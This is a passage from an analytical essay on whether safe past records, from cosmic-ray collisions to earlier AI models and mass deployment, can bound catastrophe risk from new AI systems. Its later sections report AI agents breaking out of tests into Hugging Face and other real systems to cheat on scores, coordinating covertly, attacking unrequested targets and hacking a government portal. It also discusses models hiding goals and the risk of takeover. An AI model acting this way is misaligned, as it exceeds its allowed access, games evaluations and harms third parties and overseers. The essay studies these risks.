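
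Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound in general doesn't cover disasters that become possible only after someone develops a technology, and they give nuclear war, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology as examples. The date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about dangers that did not exist until people created them. The bound still covers colliders, which are also technology, because the same collisions happen more often in nature. It would cover advanced AI only if AI had the same kind of natural counterpart.

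### What a 100 TeV collider does to the ceiling

Physicists have proposed a proton collider with a centre-of-mass energy of 100 TeV, seven times that of the LHC. A cosmic-ray proton hitting a stationary target needs about 5×10¹⁸ eV to match that collision energy, 51 times what it needs to match the LHC. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls as the inverse square of that energy, so about 2,600 times fewer can match the proposed collider than can match the LHC.

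If the new machine makes as many collisions as the LHC, cosmic rays have completed the equivalent of its programme on Earth about 40 times, compared with 100,000 times for the LHC. The upper limit on the risk based on the Earth's survival therefore rises from three in 100,000 to about 7%. The Sun has a larger surface, so its survival still gives a limit of about eight in a million. These figures assume that the cosmic rays are protons. An iron nucleus would need about 3×10²⁰ eV to match the new machine, and that is about the highest cosmic-ray energy on record. If the most energetic cosmic rays are iron, the Earth may have had almost no equivalent collisions.

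How much this matters depends on the disaster. The cosmic-ray argument still covers vacuum decay well, because head-on collisions between cosmic rays reach energies a million times higher. Black holes need a new calculation, because the new machine could make heavier ones under theories that the LHC could not reach. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis of white dwarfs and neutron stars for 100 TeV in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, and added several astrophysical sources of black holes that nobody had considered. In their abstract, they exclude stable charged black holes but make no equally firm claim about neutral ones, which were the hard case at the LHC.

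A sufficiently powerful collider would exceed the energy of every known cosmic-ray collision. The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about 3×10²⁰ eV, which corresponds to a centre-of-mass energy of about 750 TeV if it was a proton. No collisions above that energy are known to have occurred on the Earth or the Sun, so the long survival of both is not evidence that such collisions are safe.

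## Can safe results from weaker AI models bound the risk from stronger ones?

AI developers are in a similar position with every new frontier model. Each is more capable than any earlier model in at least some respects, so no earlier model has posed the same risk to the same degree. But developers have a long series of weaker models, none of which has caused a catastrophe, and they treat that record as evidence about the next model. Their argument is better than it first sounds.

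### The case for small steps

A new model usually has a lot in common with the last one. The same company builds it with similar data and safety training, and the company's staff have seen how the last model behaved in an enormous number of conversations. A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a weak form, in a model that mostly fails when it tries to use it. The developer can then fix the problem while mistakes still do little harm. Past measurements also give some idea of how much more capable the next model will be. A company that jumped straight from a weak model to a very strong one would have none of these advantages.

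OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (covered in Fortune, 2025) clearly states this view. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people at most mental work) to arrive in a single leap. It could prepare for that only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is why it initially held back its language model GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore follows a policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases each system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

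OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives the Turing test as an example of a milestone that passed quietly. People had talked for decades about the test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. After models passed the popular version, daily life carried on much as before.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it doesn't claim that they bound the risk. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would significantly change its release plans if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, thought the 2025 statement put the burden of proof in the wrong place. According to Fortune, he complained that it nudges the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

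An episode from July 2026 supports both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-release tests had caught none of these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The company reasonably took the episode as support for iterative deployment, since a small step exposed the failures before a wide release. But the episode also counts against relying on results from weaker models, because the tests that missed the failures were presumably shaped by experience with those models.

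### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives a more exact version of this argument. It considers the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, secretly pursues a harmful goal of its own. Anthropic argues that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not have reliably hidden such a goal across heavy use. If one of them had been pursuing such a goal, warning signs should have appeared, and none did. Anthropic concludes that its way of building models tends to produce models without such goals, and that Mythos Preview probably lacks them too.

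This is quite close to the cosmic-ray argument. It explains why a failure would have been visible and links the old models to the new one with the theory that similar training produces similar behaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on a later Anthropic report, presents this similarity as an assumption.

But this argument gets weaker as models improve. Opus 4.6's clean record is informative because Opus 4.6 is bad at hiding things. A model that was good at hiding things would leave a clean record whether or not it had a hidden goal, so its record would be weaker evidence about its successor. Anthropic concedes that a model might do nothing suspicious for months to avoid getting caught, though it considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6. It also gave the continuity argument less weight than before, because the gap in ability between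 Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again argues from experience with earlier models, and acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

Developers also need a rule for deciding when an old assessment no longer covers a new model. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions for extending its conclusions to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a general risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed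 publicly. If Anthropic judges that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, similarly covered every frontier model that the company planned to release, as well as smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.

These rules don't put a number on how large a step is safe, though an earlier version of Anthropic's policy did. It called for a sixfold buffer in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a dangerous ability arrived. According to the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities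 improved fairly smoothly with scale. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

### Extrapolating upwards

With cosmic rays, physicists were reasoning from stronger events to weaker ones. AI developers have to reason from weaker models to stronger ones. Suppose that r(x) is the chance of catastrophe from a model with ability x, and that it never falls as ability rises. Then for any weaker model with ability a and stronger model with ability b,

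r(a) ≤ r(b)

Many safe trials of the stronger model put an upper bound on its risk, r(b), and the same bound applies to the weaker model's risk, r(a). Safe trials of the weaker model bound only r(a). However many there are, r(b) could still be as high as 1, just as a million safe crossings by cars don't show that a bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry.

Developers can sometimes bound a model's risk using an assessment of another model that is at least as capable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it judged the risk very low partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. That inference is sensible if the assessment of Fable 5 was right. But developers cannot use it for the most capable model in existence, which is the one people worry about.

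### What scaling laws predict

Anyone extrapolating upwards needs a law to extrapolate with, and AI has some remarkably good ones. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Its loss is its average error at this, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the quantity of data or the amount of computation used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss L falls with training computation C roughly as

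L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used this kind of law to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately before training had finished, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a particular dangerous ability may hardly affect it. Suppose the ability matters for one word in a million, and acquiring it reduces the loss on those words by five units. The average loss then falls by 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

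Scaling laws for next-word error are also a less complete guide than they were in 2020. Much of the improvement in models now comes from further training after the word-prediction stage and from letting models reason for longer, and these laws don't cover either method.

### Did abilities really emerge suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects tasks, including some arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

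Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 35%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. When Schaeffer et al. gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother.

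That explains something about how models learn, but it is less comforting about risk, because many disasters are all-or-nothing, like a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer. An attacker who completes 90% of the steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. A smoother measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues describe might give warning, if somebody knows which measure to watch and what level of it is dangerous.

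Later work has not restored much confidence in prediction. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. As scale increased, the odds of learning the skill changed gradually, but a single model's performance could still jump, and developers usually train their largest model only once.

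### Jumps in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released the *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark in March 2026. It places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, who can solve all the games. The best frontier model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra got that score with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like comparison. It scored 99.9% the same day with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

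The gap between the two harnesses shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Developers also had six months to work on a published benchmark. So the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% probably overstates the change in general ability. But whatever caused the rise, anyone who had planned in March around the scores of existing models would have been badly wrong by September.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded a jump in a capability closer to an actual danger. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, published in April 2026, used a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and in three of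 its ten attempts it completed all 32, which no model had done before. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be much harder to take over.

The scoring problem also explains the difference between six extra steps and a first complete attack. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of completing all 32 is 0.08% when that probability is 80%, 3% at 90%, 19% at 95% and 72% at 99%. Real steps differ in difficulty and aren't independent, but in any long chain a model can improve steadily at each step and go quite quickly from almost never finishing to usually finishing.

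SiliconANGLE reports that Mythos Preview was the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software flaws, an ability that Anthropic's earlier models lacked. Anthropic says a later internal model, which it calls Model 2, was a smaller advance. Some models evidently advance much more than others, and nobody announced beforehand how large Mythos Preview's advance would be.

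AISI's September comparison concerned actions that nobody had requested. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the victims trust and install.)

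These rates were measured with the filters off, so they are not the rates ordinary users would face. They also count completed attacks, so Astra may have been more willing to attack or better at finishing. Still, the rate rose more than fourfold between two models from the same company, so GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was not a valid ceiling for its successor's.

### A steady average

AI progress in 2026 looks much less dramatic on a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 points a year that Epoch estimates since September 2024.

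This is the best evidence for the gradualists, but it is compatible with all the jumps above. An index over many benchmarks, like an average loss, can change little even when one ability improves sharply.

The index may also miss a change in the overall rate, because outsiders see only what companies release. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single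 jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but this explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. A forecast based on computation alone would therefore have missed most of the change.

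Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many of the conclusions match his own, and defends the cuts as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

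People already disagree about what the finding means for Anthropic's rules. One of the company's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks it now looks as if they have. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the practical worry that each model helps the next one arrive sooner, which leaves less time to check that it is safe.

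### Ten safe steps out of twenty

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a model could cause a catastrophe that weaker models could not. Suppose ability increases in 20 equal steps, and exactly one of them reaches such a threshold and causes a catastrophe. If each step is equally likely to be that one, the risk at the first step is 1/20.

Suppose that ten steps pass safely. The threshold must then be at one of the other ten, which are still equally likely. The risk at the next step is now 1/10, double the risk at the first step. After 15 safe steps the risk is 1/5, and after 19 the next step is certain to cause disaster.

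The general formula, where T is the step at which the threshold lies and k is the number of safe steps so far, is

P(T = k + 1 | T > k) = P(T = k + 1) / P(T > k)

If every step so far has been safe, the risk of the next one is the prior probability that the threshold for catastrophe lies within that step, divided by the prior probability that it lies beyond all the steps already taken. Each safe step reduces the denominator. The risk falls only if the numerator shrinks by a larger proportion, which depends on one's prior beliefs about where the threshold lies.

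The example assumes that there is a threshold on the ladder, and many people doubt that. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of no threshold, with the other 50% spread equally over the 20 steps. The risk at the first step is 1/40. The chance of getting through ten steps safely is 3/4, so the risk at the eleventh still rises, to 1/40 divided by 3/4, or 1/30. But the chance of meeting the threshold anywhere on the rest of the ladder falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3. Someone can therefore reasonably become more worried about the next model even while becoming more optimistic about AI as a whole.

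Other assumptions give other answers:

| Belief before the first step | Risk at the first step | Risk at the eleventh, after ten safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold at one of 20 steps, all equally likely | 1/20 | 1/10 |
| 50% chance of no threshold, otherwise as above | 1/40 | 1/30 |
| The same known chance of 1/20 at every step | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| The same unknown chance at every step, all values equally likely | 1/2 | 1/12 |

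The rule of three belongs with the bottom row, because it also assumes that the chance is unknown but the same every time. That is reasonable for proton collisions, since one today is no different from one at the same energy a billion years ago, but not for a series of models that developers deliberately make more capable each time. The ten safe steps are identical in all four rows, so nobody can use them to work out which row is right.

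The risk also depends on how much capability increases between releases. If AI progress doubles in speed and the company keeps the same release schedule, each release is two steps above the last instead of one. In the original example, the risk from the next release after ten safe steps is then 1/5.

### When small steps would be reassuring

A better argument would use something more informative than the absence of disaster. Suppose that developers can measure a warning score s that rises before a catastrophe becomes possible, that catastrophe requires a score of at least D, and that no single step can raise the score by more than L. The next model is then safe if

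s + L < D

If the score is 30, the danger level is 80 and the score can rise by at most 10 per step, the next four steps are safe, and the developer can measure again after each one. This kind of argument would let gradual progress support a ceiling on risk. It needs only a good measurement and a reliable limit on how fast the score can change, not a long record of safe results.

Each part is hard to obtain. The score has to track the danger itself, but AISI's average of 16 completed steps did not clearly indicate that the next model would sometimes finish all 32. The model must not behave better during the measurement than elsewhere. Most of all, the value of L needs a basis. Physicists could calculate the energy of a collision from the laws of motion, but no comparable law limits how much a dangerous ability can improve between two models. The largest rise so far is only a guess at the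 largest possible one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives little reason for optimism, since the company says that new risks have come with each new capability and expects the pattern to continue.

Slower progress would help, because it makes steps smaller and leaves more time between them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These measures make people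 more likely to notice a warning, but they can't guarantee that there will be one.

### One critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that safe experience with weaker models doesn't cover the case that matters, an AI that could defeat humanity if it tried. Until an AI has that ability, they say, people can survive its mistakes and retrain it, but once it does, it must never try, because it would succeed. Safety methods therefore have to be tested before that point and work after it on the first attempt. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

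If their argument is right, releasing a weak model was not a trial in the way a cosmic-ray collision was, because the model could not have caused the disaster. Ten thousand such releases would still count as zero trials (N = 0). The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Even if ability rises smoothly, some AI may be the first with a real chance of taking control, and its situation would differ from that of every earlier model.

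Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual change, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but argues that researchers can learn beforehand by studying deception and other failures in models too weak to do much damage, and finding out which remedies work. He also expects AI to transform research before any system can overpower humanity in the ways Yudkowsky describes, so people would have much better tools for the critical attempt than they have now.

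Christiano seems right that researchers can learn from weaker models, much as a chemist can learn a great deal about an explosive from a tiny quantity of it. But the chemist has a theory of how the result changes with quantity, and AI researchers mostly have no equivalent theory for more capable models. Anthropic has tried the kind of experiment Christiano recommends by training models to be misaligned on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, which is encouraging. However, the experiments used models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limits its confidence that the result carries over.

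## Can the safe use of AI systems so far bound future risk?

Ordinary use provides far more evidence than any laboratory test. More than a billion people now use AI systems in a typical week, and large numbers have done so since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People use them to write software, get medical advice and look for security flaws, and many try hard to make them misbehave. No AI system has yet caused mass death or a permanent loss of human control, so anyone who predicted in 2022 that such wide use would quickly end in disaster was wrong.

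In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that experience with earlier technologies should guide AI policy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They think a company will not put an AI system in charge of anything important until the system has done well at less important work, so one that took instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail long before it could do serious damage.

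That is a fair description of how careful companies behave, and it explains why a record of safe use might be some evidence about future risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not derive a probability from the record, and they doubt that anyone can, because they see no set of past events for AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of similar car accidents that insurers use to set prices. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

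Slow adoption also makes the safe record weaker evidence of future safety. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the large gap between AI models and the products people build with them. If companies are slow to hand important decisions to AI, most of the experience so far comes from essays, recipes and computer code, usually with a person checking the result. A billion people could use AI that way for years without showing whether it could safely run a power grid.

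### A ceiling of 95%

If we generously assume that every use of AI is an independent trial and that future uses will be like past ones, the limit of 3n/N applies to the expected number of disasters, where N is the number of past uses and n is the number planned. If people use AI as much next year as in all previous years combined, the absence of a disaster so far is compatible with up to three expected disasters next year, and with a probability of up to 95% that at least one occurs.

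The billion users don't help, because they increase n as well as N. If each spends an hour a week with an AI system, they accumulate about 5×10¹⁰ hours in a year. A year without a catastrophe puts the chance per hour below 6×10⁻¹¹. That is over ten times stricter than the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* as less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. At the airliners' rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, while a billion AI users would have about fifty catastrophes a year.

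One might hope that an estimate would look better. Littlewood and Strigini derive one for an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

The system has a 50% chance of failing over a further period as long as the first. A uniform prior, in which every failure probability per use is equally likely, gives nearly the same answer when the number of trials is large.

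Growing use makes both figures worse. If use has multiplied by g every year for several years and continues to do so, next year's use will be about g − 1 times all past use.

| Yearly growth in use | Next year's use compared with all past use | 95% ceiling on next year's risk | Estimate with no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | half | 78% | 33% |
| Doubling | equal | 95% | 50% |
| Tripling | twice | 99.75% | 67% |
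| Tenfold | nine times | over 99.99% | 90% |

A clean record alone doesn't justify putting the chance that AI causes a catastrophe next year much below 50%. Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, and these figures are no reason to believe it.

### Where lower figures come from

Littlewood and Strigini's general formula has two more numbers, a and b, which describe what the observer believed beforehand:

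((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

The prior works roughly like an earlier record of length b, with a failures, that the observer has already seen. Suppose a = 1, time is measured in units of the whole history of AI use, and the observer wants to put the risk over the next unit at 1%. Then b must be 98, which means the observer must start out with as much confidence as 98 previous histories of AI use would have provided. This observer would have put the risk at 1.01% before looking at the real history, so the evidence from several years and a billion users lowered the estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point.

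Someone might object that this prior leaves out the possibility that AI can't cause a catastrophe at all. Suppose we give that possibility a 50% chance and spread the other 50% evenly over all possible probabilities, from 0 to 1, that a conversation causes a catastrophe. After a billion safe conversations, the estimated chance that any of the next billion causes a catastrophe is about one in two billion.

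That estimate is so low because the even spread assumes a 50% chance that disaster, if possible at all, would strike in more than half of all conversations. The record of safe conversations rules that out almost immediately. But someone who thinks disaster, if possible at all, would follow about one conversation in a trillion learns almost nothing from a billion safe ones.

Statisticians who assess safety-critical software have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, a set of methods that prevent assessors from choosing a convenient prior. An assessor states only the belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. The method then spreads the remaining 10% of probability over possible failure rates in whatever way makes the final risk highest. The worst case is usually a failure rate low enough that it could easily have produced a clean record,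 but high enough to cause a failure soon.

For a future period as long as the past one, the results are:

| Initial confidence that disaster is impossible | Highest risk consistent with the clean record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

The first row starts from the same 50% that gave a risk of one in two billion and differs only in its treatment of the other 50%.

At best, the deployment record lets an assessor who starts with a small doubt cut that doubt to about a quarter of its initial size. Having more users doesn't reduce it further, because again only the ratio of future to past use matters. The reduction also holds only if the system and its use stay the same. Most of the reassurance comes from the initial confidence of 90% or 99%, which the assessor must justify with other evidence, such as an analysis of the system's design.

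### A billion users but only a few models

The calculations so far have treated every conversation as a separate trial. But most of the billion users talk to copies of a handful of models, and the copies of a model are identical. If one copy would do something terrible in a certain situation, the others probably would too. If that situation hasn't arisen yet, a billion conversations in other situations are no evidence of how the model would act in it.

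Littlewood and Strigini give the Bell telephone switches in the United States as an example of complex software that had proved itself in use. The switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in their shared software disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, 180 times the yearly limit.

Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority answer. Butler and Finelli explain the appeal of this approach in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the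 chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on seven inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. AI companies also train their models on overlapping text by similar methods, so trials of different companies' models aren't independent either.

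Longer testing doesn't reliably expose the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century-long test would most likely contain no joint failure. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would put the chance of joint failure at about 3×10⁻¹⁰ an hour, over 300 times too low.

One could instead count each new model as a single trial. By a rough count, about 26 models have set a new record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and none has caused a catastrophe. This gives a ceiling of about 11% for one more model of the same kind, and about 68% for ten more. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for estimating the chance that the next product of a method succeeds after n successes in a row, starting from ignorance:

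(n + 1)/(n + 2)

With 26 successes this is 27/28, which leaves a risk of 3.6% for the next model.

These figures are less misleading than any based on conversations, but they may still be too low. The 26 models are not independent, because each company builds on its previous models. The next model also can't be treated as another of the same kind, because ability can change so much between releases. Littlewood and Strigini faced a milder form of this problem with ordinary software, where they found that there was no convincing measure of how similar a new program was to its predecessors.

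### What reliability engineers learned

Aircraft engineers wanted to test software for rare failures long before AI catastrophe became a widespread concern. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

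Littlewood and Strigini then checked whether finding and fixing faults would be quicker. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed the first six faults. If the same trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the common faults turn up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini also mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

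AI companies can accumulate hours of use much faster than these engineers could. A billion copies running at once would accumulate 10¹⁰ hours in ten hours. If a billion users each spent an hour a week with a system, they would encounter one of those 5,000-year faults about 20 times a week. Wide use therefore uncovers rare problems that no laboratory would find, and developers can then fix them. This is a good argument for OpenAI's policy of gradual release. But wide use doesn't help with a fault that destroys the people who would have fixed it, or with one that appears only in situations users haven't yet created.

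Fixing a fault also changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can do unlimited harm. To become as confident in the repaired program as in the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without failure.

The same difficulty arises with driverless cars, where less is at stake. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need over 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone can't establish the safety of these cars before they go on sale, and that some comparisons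 with human drivers would take hundreds of billions of miles.

Makers of driverless cars can at least compare them with human drivers, whose rate of fatal accidents society has tolerated for a century. A fatal accident in a driverless car also kills only a few people, so the company and the regulator survive to learn from it.

Even 275 million miles is enough only if the system and the way it is used stay the same. Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, says that the argument makes this assumption. AI developers release new models every few months and keep giving them new tools, more memory and more freedom to act without supervision. A company that strictly applied the driverless-car argument would have to restart its count after each change.

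Some safety authorities accept that they can't measure how rarely complex software fails. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on methods for predicting software reliability, because nobody could have enough confidence in the results. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Engineers then had to add separate safety mechanisms so that a software failure alone would not cause a disaster.

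### Three break-ins

AI systems have not caused a catastrophe, but in 2026 they broke into other people's computers, which nobody had asked them to attack.

The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got out of an isolated test in July and into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and login details. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which measured their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

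The models were mostly trying to cheat. On 198 of the 898 test problems, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and almost all the problems the agents discussed with one another were among these. Most agents already had answers that would have passed, but they misjudged how OpenAI would mark them and kept attacking, which did not raise their scores.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack after finding ways to exchange messages. Before July, an evaluator could easily have counted those runs as 1,200 independent trials.

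*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. A testing partner's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told they had none. In the worst case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

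The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging, but rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational mistake than an alignment failure.

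The third break-in happened in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

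### How long nobody noticed

Past use of AI systems can set an upper limit on risk only if someone would have noticed a failure. That seems safe to assume for mass death, but these smaller failures went unnoticed for weeks or months.

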